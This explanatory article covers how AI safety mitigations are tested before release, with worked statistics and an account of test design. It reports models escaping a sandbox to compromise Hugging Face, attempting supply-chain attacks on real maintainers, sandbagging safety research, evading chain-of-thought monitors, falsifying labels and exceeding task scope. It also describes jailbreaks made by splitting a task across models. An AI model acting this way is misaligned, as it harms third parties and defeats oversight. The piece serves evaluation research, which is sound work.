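# Testing AI safety mitigations before release: how the tests work and how strict they should be

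## What a safety mitigation is and when it is tested

A safety mitigation is any design decision meant to make a harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, need mitigations because the same knowledge can be used to help or to harm. For example, a model that can find and repair a flaw in a web browser can often also write the code that exploits it. Before releasing a model, the developer has to decide whether its mitigations work well enough, and mitigation testing is meant to provide evidence for that decision.

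"Safety mitigation" is a broad term. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey of practice by an industry body of AI developers, covers mitigations ranging from filtering dangerous material out of the training data to helping governments set up early-warning systems. Much of the argument about releases concerns safeguards, the narrower group of mitigations that limit what users can get from a released model. A sealed-off computing environment that keeps a model away from the internet is a mitigation but not a safeguard, because it restricts the model rather than the user.

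### The main kinds of mitigation

Refusal training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer collects examples of good responses, such as refusing to give bomb-making instructions, and trains the model further to imitate them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, can therefore still get the model to use that ability, for example by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps.

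Developers can also write safety instructions into the system prompt, which is text placed before every conversation. Anthropic added wording to the system prompt shortly before it released its model Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The wording steers the model away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user does so first. Developers can change a system prompt without retraining the model, but the change only affects products that use that prompt. Companies that build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface (the API) have to supply their own.

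A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage system for cybersecurity. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic using the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. The probe passes anything that appears related to hacking to a language model trained for this task, and the two results are combined to determine whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead.

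Access limits determine who may use which version of a model. For example, Anthropic relaxes its biology safeguards only for people and organisations it has vetted through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

Monitoring after release is meant to catch what the other layers miss. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries account by account. An automated propaganda campaign may consist of requests that each look innocent, so it can be detected only by looking at them together. The company can then warn the user or close the account.

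Developers stack these layers because none is reliable alone, and they test them both separately and together. Testing one classifier shows where a weakness is, while testing the whole stack comes closer to what an attacker would face.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do without mitigations, while a mitigation test measures what is still possible once they are on. Both produce scores, sometimes on similar tasks, and a reader who confuses the two will badly misjudge the danger.

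Anthropic's September release makes the difference easy to see, because the company sold the same weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has some of those safeguards relaxed and is for vetted users. (The first such pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dates from June 2026. Anthropic later pulled it because of government directives, as Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*. The 5.2 pair of November keeps the arrangement.)

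In one capability evaluation, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off, fifty categories of crash in an old version of Firefox and asked it to turn each into a working attack that could read and copy a secret. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, with five attempts per category. In one mitigation test, the outside firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1, with safeguards on, to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. Fable 5.1 alone never produced a complete working attack. In four sessions, the testers got one by breaking the job into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects, but has not measured, that weaker models could do about as well unaided.

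The two results show how widely findings can vary for a single set of weights, but they are not a before-and-after comparison because the tasks differed.

Models called "unprotected" also differ in how much protection they have. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones. The second description fits better, because Mythos 5.1 still refuses most plainly harmful requests. Anthropic keeps a separate "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse. Refusals lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability, so Anthropic's biological-weapons evaluations relied partly on an early helpful-only version, though even that version occasionally refused.

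Some tests use set-ups between the raw model and the complete product. When Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests without a system prompt or the production classifiers, 94.67% of its responses were harmless. With the system prompt of the consumer site claude.ai, the figure was 99.53%. A safety score therefore means little unless the reader knows which layers were on.

Developers usually assess a model's capabilities first. If the model could enable severe harm, they add mitigations and test those. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added Safeguards Reports to the existing Capabilities Reports, so the two sets of findings now appear in separate documents. But capability assessments are becoming less conclusive. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known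 biological or chemical weapon, so it assumes that the model could and applies the corresponding protections. The claim that the release is safe then rests largely on the mitigations and on whatever tests show that they work.

### Risk, and three ways a harm can arise

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to estimating both for several kinds of catastrophe, and it counts any single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion as severe harm. The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. If a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 5,000 people, the expected toll is five deaths a year. A safeguard that stops nine attempts in ten reduces this to half a death a year, provided that the attackers who fail do not try again another way.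 The risk that remains after mitigation is called residual risk, and a developer has to find it acceptable before release.

Estimating either factor requires a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and with what resources. Anthropic has one threat model for people with, say, an undergraduate science degree who want to make a known weapon, and another for a well-resourced team designing a new one. A safeguard that is adequate against the first group might be useless against the second.

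Threat models differ most in where the harm starts, and this changes what a test has to look like.

A person who deliberately misuses an AI system to cause harm will rephrase requests, retry them and look for the safeguard's weakest spot. The average response to ordinary harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to how well the safeguard will hold up. The test needs people or programs that attack the safeguard on purpose, a practice known as red-teaming.

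A model can also act against its instructions when no user intends harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one had told them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A classifier that looks for malicious users doesn't address this risk, so the developer has to test whether barriers hold and whether monitors detect escape attempts. OpenAI now does this partly by having teams of its own models try to escape. The incident also showed that capability evaluations can themselves be dangerous, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

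The remaining source of harm is ordinary use by a vulnerable person, where there is no attacker and the model may be doing roughly what the user asks. Anthropic tests for this by simulating long conversations with users in distress. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.30% of single messages that posed a potential risk of suicide or self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of extended conversations. With the claude.ai system prompt, that 60% rose to 94%. The margins of error are wide (14 and 7 percentage points), but not wide enough to account for the difference. Tests of single messages would have missed the problem almost entirely. Counting refusals would also be inadequate, because turning away a person in crisis can be a failure too. Anthropic consults ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how the model should respond in such conversations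 instead of simply refusing to engage.

### From training to release

During training, engineers save snapshots, which are copies of the model at successive stages. Anthropic's evaluators test several of them and base their judgment of risk on both the release candidate's results and the trend across earlier snapshots. The same process also produces the helpful-only version, which in-house specialists and invited experts in fields such as virology and chemical defence use to find out how much the model could help someone make a weapon.

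Mitigations are developed alongside the model. At Anthropic, a Safeguards team of policy experts, engineers and threat analysts writes the usage rules, advises those training the model on what it should decline, and builds the classifiers. Evaluators then test the final snapshot of the model, with a nearly final system prompt if the test needs one. Most of this work happens in-house. To test long conversations, policy experts write a description of an imaginary user, an older Claude model plays that user, and the experts review the transcripts.

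Developers can still change the product in response to tests at this stage. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that spammers could exploit it, and added new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspect accounts. But each late fix alters the product that evaluators have just tested, so unless they repeat the test, their result describes a slightly different product from the one released.

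Outsiders also test models before release. Three firms, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had ten business days of access to study how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. METR stated that it was not verifying whether Anthropic had met any threshold in its own policies. Outside testing is expanding, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported many open questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

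The developer then decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can approve or reject it. If a model is not yet up to its safety standards, OpenAI sometimes holds it back, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

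When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 pair runs to more than 200 pages. It is the main public record of the tests, and it was written by Anthropic, which had a stake in the results.

"Before release" can mean more than one date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Employees use the model with access to the internet and company systems, so a model that acts against its instructions could do damage before OpenAI releases it.

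### False passes and false positives

Errors can enter at two levels. A safeguard can misjudge a request, and a developer can misjudge the safeguard.

| | Too lenient | Too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard decides on a request | A harmful request gets through | **False positive:** the safeguard blocks a harmless request |
| Developer decides on a mitigation after a test | **False pass:** the developer accepts a mitigation that does not meet its requirement | The developer rejects a mitigation that does meet its requirement |

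The requirement is the statement of what the mitigation must prevent, by whom and under which assumptions.

False positives are hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block 9,999 harmless requests. About 99% of the requests it blocks will then be harmless. Anthropic accepted some false positives when it launched Fable 5. It tuned the safeguards conservatively and expected them to trigger in under 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

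A developer can see its false positives because blocked users complain and engineers can review samples of blocked traffic. But a false pass looks like a success in the developer's records, so it may stay hidden until someone outside the company finds the gap, and by then the model is already in use.

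## Why it is hard to know whether a mitigation reduces a risk

A mitigation can pass a carefully run test and still fail to reduce the risk. A test measures, for example, the share of harmful requests that a model refused, but the developer wants to know how much less harm will occur once the model is in use. At least seven things can make the test result a poor guide to that reduction in harm, and repeating the test helps with only some of them.

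### Tests measure stand-ins for the harm

Developers can't safely test a classifier by having volunteers try to build a biological weapon, so evaluators measure something safer, such as whether a model answers questions about virology. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares such tests to laboratory experiments, where a result can be valid without supporting the broader claim people want to draw from it. For example, a model's skill at finding errors that evaluators have inserted into published laboratory protocols isn't direct evidence that it can help someone whose own experiment has failed. A safeguard that stops the model from finding inserted errors, but not from helping with failed experiments, would do well on the test without reducing the risk.

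Stand-ins also distort the absolute numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives safety scores on conversations that OpenAI chose because its existing models handled them badly. Easier conversations no longer showed much difference between models. Readers can use the scores to rank two models, but OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so multiplying them by the number of users would not give a reliable estimate of harm.

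A larger test would measure performance on the stand-in more precisely. It would reveal nothing more about how the stand-in relates to the harm.

### Real users differ from test users, and attackers adapt

OpenAI tested Astra in conditions closer to real use by replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees. Astra took the final turn in each task, and another model simulated the responses of its tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

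Mitigations against attackers are harder to test because attackers respond to them. OpenAI instructed AI attackers to defeat earlier GPT models and collected their jailbreaks into a fixed set. Astra refused 98.2% of the attacks in the most severe biological category, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. Because the attacks were designed for older models, GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly, and Astra was not tested against attacks designed for it. A real attacker would study Astra's answers and change the attack until something worked.

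A mitigation that blocks nearly every attempt may also fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Astra resisted an average of 99.79% of attacks on OpenAI's test of prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions in emails or web pages to try to hijack an AI agent. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9979^1000, or about 88%. The probability should be higher for attackers who learn from their failures.

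More trials with the same attackers would make the estimate more precise only for those attackers. Measuring how well the safeguard works against others requires red-teaming with new attackers who can adapt.

### Harm can move elsewhere

A test of a safeguard usually ends when the safeguard blocks the request, but an attacker can carry on. In the tests of Claude Fable 5.1 described earlier, Trajectory Labs produced complete attacks by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and giving the critical steps to a weaker model.

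A safeguard prevents less harm if some blocked attackers succeed by another route. If H is the expected harm without the safeguard, b is the share of attempts it blocks, and d is the share of blocked attackers who succeed by another route, the residual harm is H × (1 − b + bd). In the earlier example, H was five deaths a year and b was 90%, which left half a death a year if no blocked attacker found another way. If 40% of them do, the residual harm is 2.3 deaths a year, so the safeguard prevents only 54% of the harm despite blocking 90% of attempts.

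Testers cannot learn d by sending more requests to the same safeguard, because d depends on what else the attacker can use. It can also change after release as other models improve.

An improving total can also hide a kind of harmful behaviour that is becoming more common. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, the share with milder flags fell from 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.62% for Astra, but flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more common. These results do not show that one kind of misbehaviour replaced another.

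### Layers of defence may fail together

Suppose refusal training and a classifier each miss one harmful request in ten. If their errors were independent, one harmful request in 100 would get past both. But a request disguised as chemistry homework may get past both for the same reason. If the classifier misses six in ten of the harmful requests that get past refusal training, six in 100 get past both.

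OpenAI's defences against a model that acts outside its instructions could have this weakness. OpenAI relies mainly on training to make Astra behave well, with monitors as a further layer. The monitors read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, and most also see its actions. Astra's chain of thought is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, and it occasionally evaded monitors that saw only its reasoning.

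How much the layers' failures overlap depends on the type of misbehaviour. When evaluators looked at attacks on an off-limits system, monitors that also saw the model's actions detected all of them, probably because such attacks are obvious. It is much harder to spot a model doing a job badly on purpose. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

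Testing each layer separately can't measure how often the layers fail together, however many trials the developer runs. The developer has to test the layers together, which takes more trials because joint failures are rarer than single ones. Most of OpenAI's alignment tests ran with the production safeguards off, so those tests don't measure the failure rate of the whole system.

### Graders make mistakes

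A safety test can produce thousands of transcripts, so another language model often grades them. When real failures are rare, the grader's false alarms can far outnumber them. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 runs, and the grader catches nine of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will report about 109 failures, roughly eleven times the true number. More runs would make the measured failure rate more precise but would not correct this error.

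People can correct false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts. When OpenAI tested "dots", its always-on agents built on Astra, the graders flagged one run in each of two tests, and manual review found that both flags were mistaken. Missed failures are harder to correct because they are among thousands of unflagged transcripts that nobody has a reason to read.

Missed misbehaviour could also affect the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the replayed coding tasks. OpenAI identified misbehaviour there by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal it. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning instead of better behaviour. To find out, OpenAI could have people examine a random sample of the unflagged runs, looking at what the model did as well as what it wrote.

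### Developers tune the mitigation on the tests that later judge it

A developer that trains a model on a test's questions will get a score that mostly reflects memory. Subtler forms of tuning also inflate the score. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a classifier, each of which misses 5% of harmful requests, and tests them all on the same 200. Each version should miss about ten, but chance will make some look better than others. The best-looking version will typically miss only about five, so the developer will report a miss rate of about 2.5%, half the true rate.

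A larger test helps here. With 20,000 requests, the best of the 20 versions would show a miss rate of about 4.7%. But more requests of the same kind do not help if the developer has trained the mitigation to recognise that kind. In that case, the test needs material that the developer did not use during development.

OpenAI took some steps in this direction with Astra. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set came from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data. After Astra's training was complete, OpenAI also wrote two tests of whether the model obeys restrictions. In one, another model refused to approve an action. Astra never tried to get around the refusal, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 5% of runs. In the other, Astra tried to get around barriers such as "access denied" errors in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore did better than GPT-5.6 Sol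 on tests that it could not have seen in training, though the size of the improvement varied. If OpenAI uses the failures on these tests to improve its next model, it will need new tests to judge that model fairly.

### The model may recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

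The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses two measures of whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts how often a model mentions being tested without any prompting, and it asks models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The second measure is needed because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

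Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra also mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and only three days of testing, the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Running the task more times would not have removed the problem of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess another frontier model's alignment at all because the model so often mentioned being tested.

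Small cues can change behaviour considerably, at least in a model built to respond to them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes such a model, which produces a particular marker more often when its instructions indicate an evaluation. The marker almost disappeared when the researchers added that the scenario was not an evaluation. Stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because people can also evaluate a deployed model.

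If a model misbehaves less after being trained against misbehaviour, it may have become less inclined to misbehave, or it may have become better at noticing when someone is checking. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini against covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that a model conceals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from that work that the training carried over significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. This finding makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

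Højmark and colleagues, also at Apollo and OpenAI, then looked for a way to distinguish the two explanations. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a model that shares its developer's aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish them.

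To change what the model believed about the grader, the researchers trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise that as a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

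A late snapshot from a training run of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A developer that saw only the 9% figure might have judged the late snapshot honest.

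The training run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so these figures do not show how the released o3 would behave. When the researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party, such as users or the grader, it identified the right party each time. But the measurements cover only coding settings, and Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that something in the documents favoured one side.

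### How two tests of GPT-6 Astra came to disagree

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within the scope of its task when the task is very difficult or impossible. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The system card reports that at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 55.4%, and 59.6% in a later version of the test. Astra's rate was 0% throughout.

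The same system card reports a very different result from AISI. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%). *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) gives AISI's full results, which come from a version with a more realistic simulation. In that version, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for the older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. The two tests therefore also differ on which model is safer.

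This is partly because they offered different temptations. OpenAI took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model must retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI then placed a second flag on a nearby system that was easier to break into but not an authorised target. Astra left these systems alone, even though it solved only 1.3% of the assigned problems. OpenAI cautions that the test covers two planted systems and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

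In AISI's test, the model usually started with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed, and it appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra's workaround was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into outside software that the target uses. In typical severe cases, it created a false identity, contacted the software's maintainer and submitted a misleading change. A model could learn to leave a nearby server alone without learning that supply-chain attacks are also forbidden.

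The wording of the instructions also mattered. AISI's standard instructions listed the networks that were in scope but did not mention the internet. On the ten scenarios most likely to cause trouble, Astra attacked outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", the number fell to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on ambiguous instructions. Ambiguity does not explain all of it, because Astra sometimes attacked a target even after reasoning that it was out of scope. Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs on these scenarios. An automated reply told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval.

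AISI's rates of completed attacks may partly measure skill. Runs often ended because the model could not get an email address or solve a simulated CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. A less capable model could have a lower rate even if it tried to go outside the scope just as often.

Evaluation awareness could have biased the two results in opposite directions. In OpenAI's test, Astra often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible. A model that suspects a trap may behave more cautiously than usual, which would make the 0% too low. In AISI's test, language models simulated the websites and people that Astra dealt with, and Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. Concluding that nobody can get hurt may make a model less cautious, which would make the 29% too high. Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of the attacks, but they still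 find the behaviour concerning.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 supports their concern. During a test with live internet access, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions online across 122 attempts, according to AISI's technical report, which Simon Willison quotes. OpenAI states that two of these actions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached a real maintainer as part of a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed. AISI is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage, so evidence that Astra doubted its surroundings were real is only partly reassuring.

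### What more trials can and cannot reduce

The error in a test result has a random part and a systematic part. If a test measures a rate p in n independent runs, the random part has a 95% margin of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For AISI's 60 of 499, that is 2.9 percentage points, and four times as many runs would halve it. (The true margin is probably wider, because AISI's method repeats each scenario several times and runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. New scenarios therefore add more information than repeats.)

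The systematic part of the error is the difference between what the test measures on average and what the developer wants to know. It stays the same however many trials are run. More trials help to detect rare failures, including joint failures of several layers, and to avoid choosing a version that scored well only by chance. They do not help with a poor stand-in, a type of attacker nobody has tried, a grader that makes the same mistake every time or a model that recognises the test. Evaluators have to change the test to reduce those uncertainties.

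AISI's two sets of runs in the system card show the difference between repeating a test and changing its instructions. In the first 499 runs, the rate was 12%, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Another 500 runs with the same instructions would have narrowed that margin to about 2 points. When AISI made the scope explicit in a set of 500 runs, the rate fell to 0.4%.

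## Designing a test that could show a mitigation failing

A mitigation test is informative only if an ineffective mitigation would score badly on it. Evaluators have to design the test this way from the start.

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for testing safeguards against misuse. Each step prevents a different error:

1. The developer states the requirement that its safeguards must meet. Without a requirement, it could present almost any result as a success.
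2. The developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. They may limit what users can get from the model, keep certain people from using it at all, or keep the other safeguards effective over time. The list makes it harder to test one set of safeguards and release another.
3. The developer gathers evidence of several kinds, such as red-teaming, fixed sets of requests and automated attacks. Outside organisations collect or check some of it, so the result does not rest only on the developer's own judgement.
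4. The developer plans when to test the safeguards again. A safeguard that worked in March may fail in June because someone has published a new jailbreak.
5. The developer judges whether the evidence and the plan for retesting are sufficient, and explains why in writing. Outsiders can then challenge the reasoning as well as the results.

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of such a written justification in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

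### Turning a policy into a requirement

AISI's example starts from a typical line in a usage policy: "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks". This is a rule for users, and no test of the model could show that it is false. AISI turns it into a requirement for the safeguards, which must prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. It also advises developers to name the threat actors and state their assumptions. With invented details, the result might be:

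> The safeguards on the public version must stop a programmer with no hacking experience, working alone for up to 40 hours with one account, from producing a working attack that they could not have produced in the same time with other available tools. We assume this person cannot change the model's weights but can also use weaker models.

Each detail determines part of the test's design. The testers should have the same level of experience as the programmer and get 40 hours for the task. The test should count working attacks. The mention of other tools means that some testers have to attempt the same task without the model.

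Trajectory Labs produced attacks by combining Claude Fable 5.1 with a weaker model, and whether the safeguards passed depends on how the requirement is worded. They passed if it covers only attacks that Fable 5.1 produces alone, but failed if it covers any attack to which Fable 5.1 contributed. Under the requirement above, the result is undecided because nobody measured what the testers could have done with the weaker model alone. A developer that writes its requirement after seeing such results can choose the version that its safeguards meet.

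Some requirements don't involve an attacker. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety tests, distinguishes requests for harmful output from innocent requests that carry a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. It recommends measuring how likely a model is to contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be, separately from what the model is capable of. For each input, the test basically checks whether the model did the right thing, so the developer has to define the right thing first. Anthropic also warns that a claim that one model is safer than another means only that it scored better on tests somebody built, so the claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it".

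Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* gives more specific advice to researchers who study how AI affects users' wellbeing. It asks them to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, and to count both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals as failures. For the drug question, researchers could require the answer to give the standard dose and its upper limit, but not to help a user overdose if they have mentioned wanting to.

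### Comparing the model with and without the mitigation

Evaluators send the same requests to the same model with and without the mitigation, because a score for the protected model alone does not show what the mitigation contributed. If 99% of responses are harmless with a classifier and 98.9% are harmless without it, the classifier has done almost nothing. Each condition is called an arm of the comparison.

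Only the mitigation should differ between the two arms of the test. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI advises evaluators to keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed in a controlled comparison, and to use the same tools or a standard set chosen beforehand. If testers spend ten hours attacking the unprotected model and only two attacking the protected one, the protected model will look safer even if its safeguard is useless.

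A product with several safeguards needs more than two arms. Take the earlier example of refusal training and a classifier that each miss 10 of 100 harmful requests, six of them the same:

| Refusal training | Classifier | Harmful responses per 100 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 100 |
| On | Off | 10 |
| Off | On | 10 |
| On | On | 6 |

The classifier prevents 90 harmful responses when added to the unprotected model, but only four when added to a model with refusal training. A developer that tested it only on the unprotected model would greatly overestimate what it adds to the product. Removing one layer at a time from the complete product can make the developer underestimate the layers instead. Removing either one allows only four more harmful responses, so both look dispensable, but removing both allows 94 more.

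Testing every combination of k layers takes 2^k arms, or 32 for five layers. A smaller design tests the complete product, the unprotected model and versions that each lack one layer, which takes seven arms for five layers. It shows what each layer adds to the complete product, but not which layers can replace each other.

Refusal training is harder to remove than a classifier because it changes the model's weights. Evaluators have to compare the released model with a separately trained "helpful-only" version, which may differ in other ways too, so the comparison measures the effect of refusal training only approximately.

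### Choosing the requests

Tuning on the test can affect a whole release decision. On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this problem about Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots during training and used the results to guide the training. The card does not state when training stops, but nostalgebraist infers that it continues until enough tests pass. Any model released under such a rule will pass most of its tests, whether or not it is safe.

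Holding test material out of development helps, but how evaluators divide the material matters. For example, Anthropic's new test of influence operations, such as networks of fake online citizens, generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. If engineers held out 40 of the 160 conversations at random, they would almost certainly have seen other conversations from the same scenarios during development. Holding out four complete scenarios would test more fairly how the mitigation handles something new.

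Held-out tests can also show whether a training change has had a general effect. After several of its models attacked real systems, Anthropic looked for what it calls biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify what the model is already doing. More alignment training reduced this tendency on a held-out test, so the improvement did not come only from learning that test's answers.

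The test also needs harmless requests, because a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score on harmful ones. The harmless requests should cover similar subjects to the harmful ones. If the test contained only questions about poisoning someone and questions about baking bread, a classifier that blocked any mention of poison would look accurate. Adding a question about which garden plants are poisonous to dogs would reveal the error. In its tests of single messages, Anthropic drew the harmful and harmless requests from the same 16 policy areas and the same seven languages.

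For cybersecurity, Anthropic used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, such as repairing a known flaw, from real use of two older models. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Claude Opus 5's. Real requests are a better guide than invented ones to how often a safeguard will obstruct users. However, if the language model wrongly labels some defensive sessions as harmful, the test will miss any of those sessions that the classifiers would block.

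Some requests in the test should be hard enough that the current mitigation fails on them. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on Anthropic's test of recognising harmful cybersecurity exchanges. That test can still show that an update has broken something, but not that a future classifier is better.

### Checking the graders

Before relying on an automated grader, evaluators can have experts judge a sample of the same transcripts without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample has to include transcripts the grader did not flag. The experts should not know which arm a transcript came from, because they may be more lenient if they expect the mitigation to work.

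The expert sample gives two numbers: the share of real failures that the grader catches, c, and the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags, e. If the grader flags a share f of all responses, the true failure rate is approximately:

(f − e) / (c − e)

The grader in the earlier example caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable responses, so it flagged about 1.09% of all responses. The formula recovers the true failure rate of 0.1%. But when failures are rare, a small error in the assumed rate of wrong flags can change the estimate a lot. If the grader wrongly flags 0.8% of acceptable responses instead of 1%, the same result implies a failure rate of about 0.33%, more than three times as high. For rare and severe failures, it is safer to have people read every flagged transcript and a large sample of the others.

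Evaluators also need to check the grader separately in each arm. A system prompt that makes a model mention helplines more often could raise the model's score because the grader scores responses with helplines higher, even if the rest of the advice has not improved.

Comparisons between models can mislead if each model has a different grader. In one hacking benchmark, Anthropic had each model judge whether its own attacks exploited the intended flaw. The benchmark's developers had validated this kind of judging against expert-audited transcripts, but a difference between two models' scores could still partly reflect a difference in how they grade.

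### Freezing the product and retesting it

A test result applies to a particular configuration, including the model snapshot, the system prompt, the classifier and its blocking threshold, and the tools available to the model. For example, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with a nearly final system prompt, so its results with the prompt apply to a draft. Freezing the configuration before the test prevents the developer from combining the best results from versions that nobody will use together.

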